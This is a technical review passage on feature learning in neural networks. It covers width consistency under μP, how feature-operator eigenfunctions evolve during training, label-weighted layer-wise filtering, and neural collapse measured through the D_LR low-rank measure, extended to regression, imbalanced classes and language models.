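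*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation for networks with one hidden layer. Under μP, a newly initialised network is effectively a set of independent samples from one fixed distribution, and a wider network contains more samples. Networks of different widths should therefore end up close to each other after training. Under the standard parameterisation, the initial weights already differ systematically with width when measured on a common scale.

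Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the idea in networks of practical size trained under μP. They mostly used each training example only once, or with heavy random alterations, to avoid effects of memorisation. The width at which the loss curves nearly stopped changing depended on the task:

| task | network | approximate width |
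|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (five million small images) | residual network | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes | residual network | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, one pass | transformer | 4,000 |

For image networks, width here means the number of channels per layer. Wide networks performed equally well, and their predictions also agreed on individual test inputs, so they had learned similar functions.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the feature kernels became more similar as the width grew, measured by the centred alignment between each network's kernel and that of the widest network. This is good evidence that the strong eigenfunctions agree but little evidence about the weak ones, because the alignment weights each direction by its squared eigenvalue. Suppose two kernels share nine eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1, and each has another 500 with eigenvalue 0.01 that are orthogonal to all of the other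 kernel's eigenfunctions. Their alignment would still be above 0.99.

Agreement was best early in training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, narrow networks at first matched the wide ones and then fell behind, and wider networks kept up for longer. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, repeated passes over the same data increased the differences between widths. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) proves a related result for lazy training: a finite network first learns along the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width neural tangent kernel, at rates given by their eigenvalues, even if its width grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

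Random variation between seeds accounts for only part of these differences. Narrowness also shifts the learned function systematically. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes most of the variation between seeds, but in single-pass training, one wide network still outperformed a large ensemble of narrower ones.

To find the source of this shift, Vyas and colleagues examined the neural tangent kernel, averaged over many random initialisations. In a three-layer network learning a quadratic polynomial on a sphere in the lazy regime, width hardly affected the eigenvalues but did change the eigenfunctions. In narrow networks, more of the target lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which slowed learning. Strong feature learning could reduce the effect. The kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5M showed the same pattern. Their eigenvalues were very consistent across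 widths, but their cumulative power differed noticeably.

These measurements are of the neural tangent kernel, so they don't establish how the eigenfunctions of T behave. They do show that matching spectra are weak evidence that two networks have the same features. The eigenfunctions of T would be easy to compare between networks. They are functions of the same inputs, so one can compute their inner products on a common test set, even if the networks differ in width and their eigenvectors u_k therefore have different numbers of entries. Where eigenvalues are nearly equal, it would again be safer to compare the spans of groups of eigenfunctions.

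## How do the eigenfunctions change during training?

Nam and colleagues began with the small single-input network because functions of hundreds or thousands of inputs, which most networks have, can't be plotted. Its eigenfunctions resembled orthogonal polynomials at first and later included one that fits the step function.

### From polynomials to a step

It takes many polynomials to approximate a step closely. We can estimate how many by using the Legendre polynomials in place of the untrained network's eigenfunctions. The constant polynomial accounts for the average of the step. Of the remaining variance, the straight line captures 75%, the cubic 11% and the quintic 4%, while the even polynomials capture none. The approximation then improves slowly, because the first k polynomials leave out roughly 0.64/k of the variance. Twenty polynomials capture 97% of it, and a hundred capture 99.4%.

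With frozen features, the last layer has to approximate the step function by combining eigenfunctions like these. Nam and colleagues give two counts of how many it needs, about 20 in a figure caption and about 100 in the main text. Judging by the polynomials, either could be right, depending on how much error one tolerates. After full training, the last layer needs only one eigenfunction.

### Digits and photographs

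For images, we have to rely on summary numbers. Nam and colleagues found that full training lowered the effective dimension of the spectrum from 118.8 to 11.2 for the convolutional network of width 1,024 on MNIST. However, test accuracy was 99.1%, only slightly higher than with frozen features.

On CIFAR-10, the result depended heavily on the architecture. The table compares an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) with a four-layer fully connected network. Both have a last hidden layer of width 512, and the values are from the end of training, after 200 epochs (passes through the data).

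| network | effective dimension of the spectrum | effective dimension of the utilisations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| fully connected | 129.9 | 34.6 |

ResNet18 ended close to the minimum effective dimension of the utilisations, which is ten for a network with ten independent outputs. The fully connected network relied on about 35 eigenfunctions, and its activations varied appreciably in many more directions that contributed little to the output. Its eigenfunctions also suited the task poorly. On test images, the first ten covered less than a quarter of the space of target functions, and all 512 covered less than half.

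The architecture alone doesn't explain this, because the same type of fully connected network dropped to about ten directions within a few epochs on MNIST. In their later paper, Nam and colleagues suggest that surplus directions indicate a bottleneck in the earlier layers, such as limited expressivity. If so, the bottleneck did not stop the network from fitting its training set, on which a fully connected network reached 99.8% accuracy. Perhaps the earlier layers could separate the classes but could not give all the images of one class similar representations.

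### How early the change comes

At initialisation, ResNet18's output lay almost entirely along the first eigenfunction, so it was nearly the same for every image. After one epoch, the first ten eigenfunctions dominated the output. After five epochs, the second to tenth eigenvalues had become similar in size, with a sharp drop after the tenth. Test accuracy kept improving until epoch 200.

Nam and colleagues also examined changes within the first epoch, which consisted of about 100 gradient steps on batches of 512 images. The largest relative change came in the first quarter, or about 25 steps. The same was true of the fully connected network, although its features changed less over the epoch. The pattern was similar with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, and the leading eigenfunctions of ResNet18 stood out from the others even more clearly.

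A few training steps can have such a large effect because an eigenvalue adds up contributions from all the neurons. Suppose training adds either 0.1·g(x) or −0.1·g(x) to each of 1,000 activations, where g is a function of mean square one that is orthogonal to all the original activations. The squared coefficients sum to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so g is nearly an eigenfunction, with an eigenvalue of about 10. For the idealised ReLU neurons from earlier, every eigenvalue after the first is 0.341, so the new function would have the second-largest eigenvalue, even though each activation changed by only about a sixth of its standard deviation.

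The change can come after the network has fitted its training examples. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, a task known for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. By step 200, the transformer had fitted all its training examples, but its test accuracy was only 5% and its feature operator was still far from having one direction per output. By step 3,000, test accuracy had reached 99.8% and the operator had come much closer to that structure.

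The eigenfunctions after training also depend on the initial weights. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 starting from random weights, weights trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), or weights trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Starting from pretrained weights carries over the feature map but not the eigenfunctions, which change when the data distribution changes. Training all the layers then changed the eigenfunctions substantially, but their final quality followed the same order as their initial quality, with ImageNet best, random weights second, and MNIST worst.

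### What one gradient step does to the spectrum

In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo and colleagues work out a coordinated change of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. The input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries. The target is g(w*·x) plus noise, where w* is a fixed unit vector, so only one direction of the input matters. Each of the m neurons computes σ(w_j·x), where σ is a nonlinear function and w_j is a vector of random incoming weights. Its output weight a_j is also random. The theory applies when d, m and the number of training examples n are all large and in fixed proportion.

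A single gradient step on the incoming weights, with a large learning rate η, changes w_j by approximately

(μη/(n√m)) a_j Σ_i y_i x_i,

where μ is the average slope of g and the y_i are the training labels. The sum is the same for every neuron, so all the neurons move along one line, by amounts proportional to their output weights a_j. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y·x is μw*, so this line points approximately along w*.

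Before the step, the incoming weights vary equally in all directions, with covariance matrix I/d, where I is the identity matrix. Afterwards their covariance is approximately

Γ/d, with Γ = A·I + B w*w*ᵀ.

This is a "spiked" covariance, because the weights vary more along w* than along any other direction. A stays close to 1 unless the learning rate η is comparable to d. B, the strength of the spike, is about μ⁴η²d/m², and it approaches a constant if η grows like √d.

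Lobo and colleagues then prove that the feature kernel, averaged over neurons, is approximately

k_1(x, x') = k_0(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x'),

where k_0 is the kernel before the step. With A = 1, the matrix Γ^(1/2) multiplies an input's component along w* by √(1 + B) and leaves the other components alone. As far as the kernel is concerned, updating the weights is thus equivalent to stretching the data along w*. The new eigenfunctions are those of the old kernel under the stretched distribution, evaluated at stretched inputs.

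For ReLU neurons, the leading eigenfunction before the step is proportional to |x|, the length of the input, which is nearly constant when d is large. Its eigenvalue is about 0.159, the squared mean activation of a neuron. The next d eigenfunctions are linear functions of the input, each with an eigenvalue of about 1/(4d). The step raises the eigenvalue of w*·x to about (A + B)/(4d), while the eigenvalues of linear functions in perpendicular directions stay at A/(4d). With d = 300, A = 1 and B = 9, the eigenvalue of w*·x rises from 0.0008 to 0.008. If we then freeze the hidden layer, the last layer learns this function ten times as fast as the other 299 linear functions.

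The leading eigenfunction also changes shape slightly. It is close to the average activation over all neurons, and after the step the neurons respond more strongly to inputs with a large positive or negative component along w*. The eigenfunction therefore gains a quadratic part proportional to |x|((w*·x)²/|x|² − 1/d), with a coefficient of roughly 0.7B/d, or 0.02 in the example. The coefficient becomes large only if B is comparable to d, and then the terms that the approximation neglects also matter.

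In *How does feature learning change the function space evolution?*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lobo and colleagues emphasise that such a step deforms the kernel instead of merely rescaling it. They also conclude that the eigenvalues decay at the same overall rate as before. The lower bound, which shows that no eigenvalue shrinks by more than a constant factor, is the firmer half of this result. The upper bound contains an additive constant, so it is uninformative about the smallest eigenvalues.

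The theory explains how one useful direction can stand out from hundreds of others after a single step, but not why ten directions account for nearly all of the variation in ResNet18 at the end of training. It also requires μ to be non-zero. If the target is (w*·x)² − 1, for example, the average of y·x is zero, so this step doesn't move the neurons in a common direction.

### Does quality or strength come first?

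To become useful, an eigenfunction has to gain both quality and strength. Nam and colleagues tracked both for individual eigenfunctions while ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-100. Throughout training, the stronger eigenfunctions had higher quality and utilisation, and their quality improved faster.

They contrast this with silent alignment, an effect that Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan described in 2021 for linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. There, quality comes before strength. We can see why in a network with a single hidden layer. Let Φ(x) = Vx, where V is a matrix of weights, and let the output be w·Vx. The d inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and mean square one, and the target is β·x, with β of length one. As long as the output is close to zero, gradient flow on the squared error gives

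dw/dt = Vβ and d(Vβ)/dt = w.

The vectors w and Vβ therefore make each other grow exponentially. For a direction v perpendicular to β, Vv hardly changes. Suppose w and Vβ start perpendicular to each other, each with length ε, and every linear function of mean square one starts with strength ε². The strength of β·x is then ε² cosh(2t), and the output is ε² sinh(2t) times the target. The table shows the result for ε = 0.001. The last two rows account for the slowing of growth as the output approaches the target.

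| time | strength of the target function | strength of other linear functions | output as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.000001 | 1.1% |
| 7.25 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.000001 | 97% |

In practice, the initial strengths are not exactly equal, and the leading eigenfunction starts as an arbitrary linear function. With 100 inputs, its quality would be around 1/100. By time 3, the target function is 200 times as strong as its competitors, so the quality of the leading eigenfunction is close to 1. But its strength is still only 0.0002 and the error has hardly fallen, so the alignment is called "silent" because it doesn't appear in the learning curve.

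The two findings partly agree, because in both networks the strongest eigenfunction has the highest quality at any given time after the start. They differ in timing. In the linear network, quality is nearly complete before strength becomes appreciable, whereas in ResNet18 the two increased together. This is probably because silent alignment needs very small initial weights, so that a long period of growth passes before the output matters. Networks with ordinary initial weights have no such period. Nam and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by shrinking the initial weights of ResNet18.

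Estimation error may also contribute to the reported correlation, because an estimate that mixes several weak eigenfunctions spreads the properties of each across the whole group.

### Filtering by the labels, layer by layer

In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues propose a theory of networks with many layers, in the limit where the initial weights are very small, and smaller still in later layers. In this limit, the layers learn one after another, and the neurons within a layer don't influence each other.

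Let z(x) be the activations of a layer that has already been trained, and let the labels y_i average to zero. A neuron in the next layer, with incoming weights w, changes in each step by approximately

η(c_0 û + c_1 Ĉw), where û = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z(x_i) and Ĉ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z(x_i)z(x_i)ᵀ.

The constants c_0 and c_1 are random and differ from neuron to neuron. The vector û is the direction most correlated with the label. The matrix Ĉ is the sample estimate of M for this layer, except that each example is weighted by its label. With two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, Ĉ is half the difference between the unweighted estimates computed on each class separately.

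For example, three independent activations with mean zero might have mean squares of 10, 3 and 1 in one class and 10, 1 and 1 in the other. The eigenvalues of M are then 10, 2 and 1, so the feature operator ranks the first activation highest, although that activation cannot help tell the classes apart. The label-weighted matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 0 for the same activations, so it ranks the second highest.

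Over many steps, training multiplies the component of w along each eigenvector of Ĉ by exp(c_1λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t includes the learning rate. Since c_1 can have either sign, the eigenvectors with the largest |λ| soon dominate. Dandi and colleagues turn this into an explicit procedure without backpropagation. In each layer, they keep û and the leading eigenvectors of Ĉ, project the activations onto them, and feed the result into a new set of random nonlinear neurons. After the last layer, they fit a linear output.

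In terms of functions, each eigenvector they keep gives a function φ that maximises

|average of y·φ(x)²|

among functions that cost one unit of squared weight and are perpendicular, in the space of weights, to those already chosen. If we leave out y, the first maximiser is the leading eigenfunction of the layer's feature operator, apart from its scale. The strong eigenfunctions of the current layer are still cheap, but they now have to be related to the label as well. The next layer's feature kernel depends on the input only through the chosen functions, so its eigenfunctions reflect the target even though its neurons are random.

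The theory also predicts when a network has enough data to find a given direction. The correlation in the formula has to exceed the sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Dandi and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, with animals as one class and vehicles as the other. They computed the eigenvectors of Ĉ from n images and compared them with reference eigenvectors computed from 60,000. The overlap between individual eigenvectors and their references rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes.

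Repeating the filtering in several layers can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In one synthetic task, the target depends on a quadratic function of hidden variables that are themselves quadratic functions of the d inputs. A kernel chosen in advance needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while the layered procedure needed on the order of d^2.5. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million examples versus 100,000.

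It is less clear how closely ordinary training follows this procedure. Dandi and colleagues compared the functions it selects with the eight leading directions in each hidden layer of a network trained by gradient descent. When they trained the layers one at a time, the overlap in each layer rose mainly while that layer was training, as the theory predicts. When they trained all layers together, as is usual, the overlap no longer rose in such distinct stages. The procedure could match or beat gradient descent in test error when there were few examples or few training steps. With enough of both, gradient descent had lower test error, so the theory is a better guide to early training than to late training.

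### Earlier hidden layers

We can apply the feature operator to any hidden layer by treating that layer's activations as Φ(x). Canatar and Pehlevan found that the kernels of deeper layers align more with the target. They also measured how well each layer's kernel aligns with the plain inner product of the input images, and found that this alignment decreases from the first layer to the last. Their better-performing networks generally had less alignment with the input inner product in every layer.

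Canatar and Pehlevan followed the spectra of the last two hidden layers in three of the networks over 5,000 epochs. In the network with the lowest test accuracy, 58%, the eigenvalues grew a lot but remained spread over many directions. Even so, the ten leading eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer came to contain the target in roughly equal parts, while alignment with the target barely improved in the layer before it. In the network with the highest test accuracy, 95%, both layers came to have only a few strong directions. They measured the spectra on the training set, which all three networks fitted perfectly, so we can infer little about new images from the eigenfunctions' overlaps with the target.

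Overlaps with the target are harder to interpret in earlier layers, because further nonlinear layers follow them rather than just a linear last layer. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, x_1 and x_2, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. A layer that passes on x_1 and x_2 unchanged has two eigenfunctions, and both have quality zero, even though the layer provides everything the network needs to compute the target. The product equals |x_1 + x_2| − 1, which the next layer can compute with two ReLU neurons and a bias.

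The reverse can also happen, as Nam and colleagues showed with greedy training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They attached a temporary output layer to the first part of the network, trained the two together, removed the output layer, froze the first part, and repeated the process with the next part. Each part thus learned to classify the images by itself. The leading eigenfunctions of the early layers had much higher quality than under ordinary training. But quality stopped improving in the later layers, and the last hidden layer had lower quality and test accuracy than under ordinary training.

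The spectra also differed. In the network's third stage, the effective dimension was 348 after greedy training and 608 after ordinary training. In the fourth stage, it was 90 after greedy training and 279 after ordinary training. With ordinary training, only the last hidden layer was reduced to about ten directions. An early layer that discards everything unrelated to the labels it can already predict may also discard information that later layers would need to predict more accurately.

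This result matters for low-degree filtering, which also trains each layer against the labels and then keeps it fixed. Dandi and colleagues found that ordinary backpropagation needed less data and fewer steps than layer-by-layer gradient descent to overtake their procedure. They say the theory still leaves out several things, including how later layers correct earlier features.

In their later paper, Nam and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer, because the others added little information about how rich the training was. The earlier layers can still help diagnose a failure. When they trained two networks on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch of training examples, the early layers barely aligned with the target and test accuracy was far lower.

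### Language models

The definition of T applies unchanged to a language model. An input is a stretch of text, Φ(x) is the list of activations from which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and q is a distribution over texts. One could compute M at successive checkpoints during pretraining and track how its eigenvalues change. Nam and colleagues point out that large language models differ in architecture and data from the networks they studied, and are typically much wider.

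Some of the measures would need changes for language models, however. An image classifier may have ten outputs and 512 activations, but a language model usually has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token, and only a few thousand activations. Its outputs can therefore span every direction in activation space. If they do, all eigenfunctions have the same utilisation, whatever the model has learned, and the effective dimension of the utilisations equals the width. A measure like cumulative power, which gives more weight to larger outputs, would be more informative.

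Quality is also harder to measure on text than on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has one correct label, but many tokens can follow the same text. The natural targets are the true probabilities of the next token, which are unknown. Using the token that actually follows instead adds noise, which lowers the measured quality of even perfect features. Activations at neighbouring positions in a document also resemble each other, so a million positions from a few hundred documents may determine the eigenfunctions less accurately than a much smaller number of independent texts.

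## When does a network use only as many eigenfunctions as outputs?

A network with C linearly independent outputs needs about C eigenfunctions to express them. ResNet18 came close to this minimum on CIFAR-10, but the fully connected network used about 35 eigenfunctions for the same ten outputs. Nam and colleagues measure how far a network is from the minimum by comparing its feature operator T with an ideal one.

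### The minimum projection operator

Let P be the projection onto the space that the network's learned outputs span. The minimum projection operator is

T_MP[u] = a_1 ⟨1, u⟩ 1 + a_2 P[u],

where a_1 and a_2 are positive numbers and 1 is the constant function. The second term multiplies every function in the output space by a_2 and sends every function orthogonal to that space to zero. The first term gives the constant function a separate weight, because the first eigenfunction of most networks is nearly constant.

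Suppose a network has fitted a training set with C equally common classes, and let q be the uniform distribution over that set. Output i is then the function 1_i, which is 1 on class i and 0 elsewhere. The C outputs add up to the constant function, so P leaves the constant function unchanged and T_MP multiplies it by a_1 + a_2. Combinations of the outputs that average to zero form a space of dimension C − 1. They are orthogonal to the constant function, so T_MP multiplies them by a_2. The spectrum therefore consists of a_1 + a_2 once, a_2 repeated C − 1 times, and zeros. The spectrum of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 came close to this pattern.

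### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when one keeps training an image classifier after it has fitted all its training examples. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

1. The activations of all training inputs in class i converge to a single vector, the class mean μ_i.
2. After subtraction of their average μ_g, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.
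3. The last-layer weights of each output point in the direction of the centred class mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the input's activations.

The first two parts follow if T equals T_MP. The functions √C·1_i are orthonormal, so the kernel of P is C for two inputs of the same class and 0 for inputs of different classes. The feature kernel K(x, x') is therefore a_1 + C a_2 within a class and a_1 between classes. For two inputs of the same class,

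|Φ(x) − Φ(x')|² = K(x, x) + K(x', x') − 2K(x, x') = 0,

so their activations are identical, which is the first part. It follows that μ_i·μ_i = a_1 + C a_2 and μ_i·μ_j = a_1 for different classes. Averaging over j gives μ_i·μ_g = a_1 + a_2, and averaging over i as well gives |μ_g|² = a_1 + a_2. The inner products of the centred means are then

(μ_i − μ_g)·(μ_j − μ_g) = (C − 1)a_2 if i = j, and −a_2 otherwise.

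All centred means have the same length, and any two have a cosine of −1/(C − 1). This is the second part.

For the other two parts, Nam and colleagues refer to a theorem of Papyan and colleagues. With squared error, we can also check them directly. The shortest weights that fit the training set are w_i = (μ_i − μ_g)/(C a_2), with a bias that makes output i equal to

1/C + w_i·(Φ(x) − μ_g).

This is 1 on class i and 0 on the others. On a new input, the largest output belongs to the class with the closest mean, because the centred means all have the same length.

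### The converse requires centring

Now suppose that we know only the first two parts of neural collapse. Write m_i for the centred mean μ_i − μ_g. The feature kernel for an input of class i and one of class j is

|μ_g|² + μ_g·m_i + μ_g·m_j + m_i·m_j.

The last term has the values we just derived, but the two middle terms make T differ from T_MP unless μ_g is orthogonal to every m_i, which neural collapse doesn't require. For example, suppose a network has a single activation, which is 3 on every input of one class and 1 on every input of the other. The centred means are 1 and −1, so both parts hold. T_MP has two eigenfunctions for two classes, but T has only one here, which is 1.34 on the first class and 0.45 on the second.

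Even if μ_g is orthogonal to every m_i, matching the two kernels gives a_1 = |μ_g|² − a_2, which is negative if the average activation is small. If the activations average to zero, the constant function has eigenvalue zero, which the definition of T_MP excludes.

Subtracting μ_g from all activations solves both problems because only m_i·m_j remains. The first two parts of neural collapse therefore hold exactly when the centred operator is a positive multiple of the projection onto the combinations of outputs that average to zero.

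### How far a network is from the minimum

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two operators are apart from their scale. We first centre each operator A by removing the constant function on both sides:

c(A) = (I − |1⟩⟨1|) A (I − |1⟩⟨1|),

where I leaves every function unchanged and |1⟩⟨1| replaces a function with its average. The alignment is the cosine between the centred operators,

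CKA(A, B) = Tr(c(A)c(B)) / (‖c(A)‖ ‖c(B)‖),

where Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖c(A)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The low-rank measure of Nam and colleagues is

D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP).

D_LR is 0 for a network at the minimum, whatever the values of a_1 and a_2. The calculation compares the activations with the network's own outputs and doesn't use the correct labels, so D_LR can be low even for a network that has learned shuffled labels.

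For balanced classes, we can write the alignment in terms of the eigenvalues τ_k of the centred T. Let s_k be the share of the k-th eigenfunction's mean square that lies in the space of zero-average output combinations. Then

CKA(T, T_MP) = Σ_k τ_k s_k / √((C − 1) Σ_k τ_k²).

As in the comparison of networks of different widths, many weak eigenfunctions have little effect on the alignment. Suppose that nine eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 span the centred output space for ten classes, and 500 others with eigenvalue 0.05 are unrelated to the outputs. These 500 account for 74% of the total variance of the activations, but D_LR is only 0.06. D_LR is much more sensitive to differences among the nine large eigenvalues. If we remove the 500 weak eigenfunctions and make one of the nine eigenvalues four times as large as the others, D_LR is 0.18, even though the network uses only the nine functions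 that span the output space.

In 2024, Nam and colleagues set the cutoff for the minimal regime at 0.1. They chose this value because it matched their visual judgement of the plots, and they acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary.

### Tests against other measures

In one test of whether D_LR tracks richness where other measures might not, Nam and colleagues trained a network with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁶ while weight decay shrank the parameters. After 200 epochs, training accuracy was still about 10%, and the squared length of the parameter vector had fallen from 3,100 to 0.00002. Variation within classes had practically vanished and similarity to the initial kernel had dropped from 1.0 to 0.20, both of which would normally suggest rich training. D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating that the network had not become richer.

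However, the alignment of 1.0 is hard to interpret because it may be a ratio of two numbers close to zero. The within-class variance had fallen to about 10⁻¹⁷, and a network that performs at chance also has little variation between classes.

The second test divided the targets by a constant α, which should make training lazier as α grows. All three networks in the table reached 100% training accuracy.

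| measure | α = 0.2 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_LR | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| similarity to the initial kernel | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| squared length of the parameters | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| NC1 | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |
| within-class variance | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The three networks ranked in the expected order by D_LR but in the opposite order by NC1, a standard measure of the first part of neural collapse. Similarity to the initial kernel showed no trend, and its low values imply that the features changed a lot even for α = 20. The test therefore compares richer with less rich training and doesn't include a truly lazy network.

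The comparison is also unfair to NC1, which is the trace of the within-class covariance multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of the covariance of the class means. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to directions in which the class means don't differ. Nam and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable, so they added 10⁻⁴ in every direction before inverting, which gives those directions a weight of 10,000 instead. Their NC1 values are roughly 7,000 to 12,000 times the within-class variance in both tests. The last two rows of the table are therefore almost the same measurement, and both shrink whenever all the activations shrink. A simple ratio of within-class to between-class variance would have been a stronger baseline.

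Grokking is a more convincing test because the training accuracy stays the same throughout. For the transformer that learned division modulo 97, D_LR fell from 0.51 at step 200, when the model could solve few new problems, to 0.11 at step 3,000, when it could solve nearly all of them. The training set contained half of the 9,312 possible problems, which are split equally among the 97 answers. Nam and colleagues used no weight decay, so a pressure towards small weights cannot explain the change.

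### Which networks reach the minimum

The table shows results for ResNet18 and VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained on the full datasets.

| network | dataset | effective dimension of the spectrum | effective dimension of the utilisations | D_LR | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.0044 | 99.7% |
| VGG16 | MNIST | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.018 | 99.4% |
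| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 0.0031 | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0011 | 93.3% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.025 | 78.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 0.074 | 71.9% |

All six use about as many eigenfunctions as they have outputs. The number of outputs also determined how many eigenfunctions ResNet18 used when Nam and colleagues trained it on 10, 20 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With 10 and 20 classes, the spectrum had another small irregularity at twice the number of classes, but they did not investigate it.

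The number of eigenfunctions also depends on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 used far more than the minimum when trained on 1,000 images but reached the minimum with 5,000. Its last hidden layer is 512 units wide, enough to fit a few hundred images with frozen features but not many thousands. This explains why the network learns new features but not why it ends up with so few, which Nam and colleagues leave as an open question.

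Weight decay helps but isn't necessary. On CIFAR-10, D_LR was 0.05 without weight decay, 0.015 with a decay of 10⁻⁴, and 0.003 with 10⁻³. Batch normalisation made a much larger difference for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where D_LR was 0.66 without it and 0.073 with it. A network can have a high D_LR even when its features change. The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 changed its features, but its D_LR was 0.48, close to the 0.51 of a convolutional network on MNIST with frozen features.

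### One output instead of ten

Neural collapse concerns classes, but T_MP requires only the outputs, so Nam and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on MNIST as a regression problem. The network had a single output whose target was the digit itself, and an output between 6.5 and 7.5 counted as a 7.

The trained network relied on two eigenfunctions, one nearly constant and one that encoded the digit. With ten separate outputs for the same images, it relied on ten. The minimum therefore depends on the number of independent outputs, not the number of classes. In the ideal single-output case, the activations for the ten digits lie at equal intervals along a straight line, so the class means are as far from a simplex as possible. All images of a digit still share one activation vector.

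The definition of T_MP needs a small correction for regression. With one output, P projects onto the digit function alone, which isn't orthogonal to the constant function. If the ten digits are equally common, their overlap is 0.84. With a_1 = a_2, neither eigenfunction of T_MP would be constant. We can avoid this by adding the constant function to the output space, which makes sense because the bias can already produce it. This doesn't change D_LR, which removes the constant function first.

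Other researchers have extended neural collapse to regression directly. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) cites a paper on its prevalence in regression with several outputs.

### Unequal targets

T_MP weights all output directions equally, but some tasks do not. For example, the linear network that illustrated silent alignment could have two outputs, with uncorrelated targets whose root mean squares are 4 and 1. Gradient flow keeps the two layers balanced, so after training the feature operator has eigenvalues of about 4 and 1. D_LR is then 0.14, above the threshold, even though the network uses only two eigenfunctions and its features are about as rich as they can be.

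Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. If class i makes up a fraction π_i of the data, the kernel of P is 1/π_i for two inputs in that class, so T_MP requires rare classes to have longer activation vectors. But in real networks under strong imbalance, the rare classes can become indistinguishable in the last layer, an effect known as minority collapse. Theorists have proposed simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) as another target geometry for imbalanced data. Nam and colleagues restrict their definition to balanced classes.

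A network can use fewer than C eigenfunctions if we only need the correct output to be the largest. Suppose ten class means are equally spaced around a circle in a plane of activations, and each output's weights point towards its own class mean. The correct output is then always the largest, with only two eigenfunctions apart from the constant. Cross-entropy allows this arrangement, but squared error doesn't because it requires the other nine outputs to be zero.

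### More outputs than activations

A language model must share directions between outputs. A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, so a network of width p can arrange at most p + 1 classes as a simplex. The models in Wu and Papyan (2024), *Linguistic Collapse*, have widths of 64 to 1,024 but must distinguish 29,233 tokens.

D_LR loses its meaning when the outputs span every direction in activation space. P then leaves all combinations of activations unchanged, so the ideal operator has equal eigenvalues in all p directions. D_LR would therefore be lowest for activations that vary equally in every direction, which is the opposite of low rank.

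With up to 2p classes, the class means can still form an orderly arrangement at the corners of an orthoplex. These corners lie at the two ends of each axis, so any two means are at least 90 degrees apart. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) reports that collapse still occurs when classes far outnumber activations, but the class means form figures other than the simplex.

Real text violates the other usual conditions for neural collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, training rarely lasts more than a few epochs, and the same context can have several continuations. Wu and Papyan give an example from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, over half of which begin with "Once upon a time". A comma follows in only three-quarters of these cases. The activations depend only on the context, so they are identical whichever token follows. They cannot equal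 the class mean of every continuation unless those means are all the same.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers, with up to 205 million parameters each, on these stories. Larger models and longer training led to partial collapse. The class means spread more evenly over a sphere, the network's prediction more often matched the class with the nearest mean, and variation within classes appeared to fall sharply with scale. However, the last-layer weights did not align with the class means.

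This last result is less secure than the others. To compare two classes, Wu and Papyan divide the within-class variance by the squared distance between the class means, then divide by that squared distance again, which makes the result depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten would reduce the measure by a factor of 100 without changing the geometry. They also report that class means grow longer as width increases, which could produce such a trend by itself. Abrahao (2026) traces a spurious scaling trend in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* to a measure of this kind. The trend was no longer consistent with the standard measure in place.

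Abrahao also points out a flaw in a common test for the simplex. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. If all C vectors have the same length, expanding this square shows that the average cosine between two of them is −1/(C − 1), whatever their arrangement. Each corner of a square, for example, has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the other three, which average −1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron. Establishing a simplex requires showing that the individual cosines are nearly equal.

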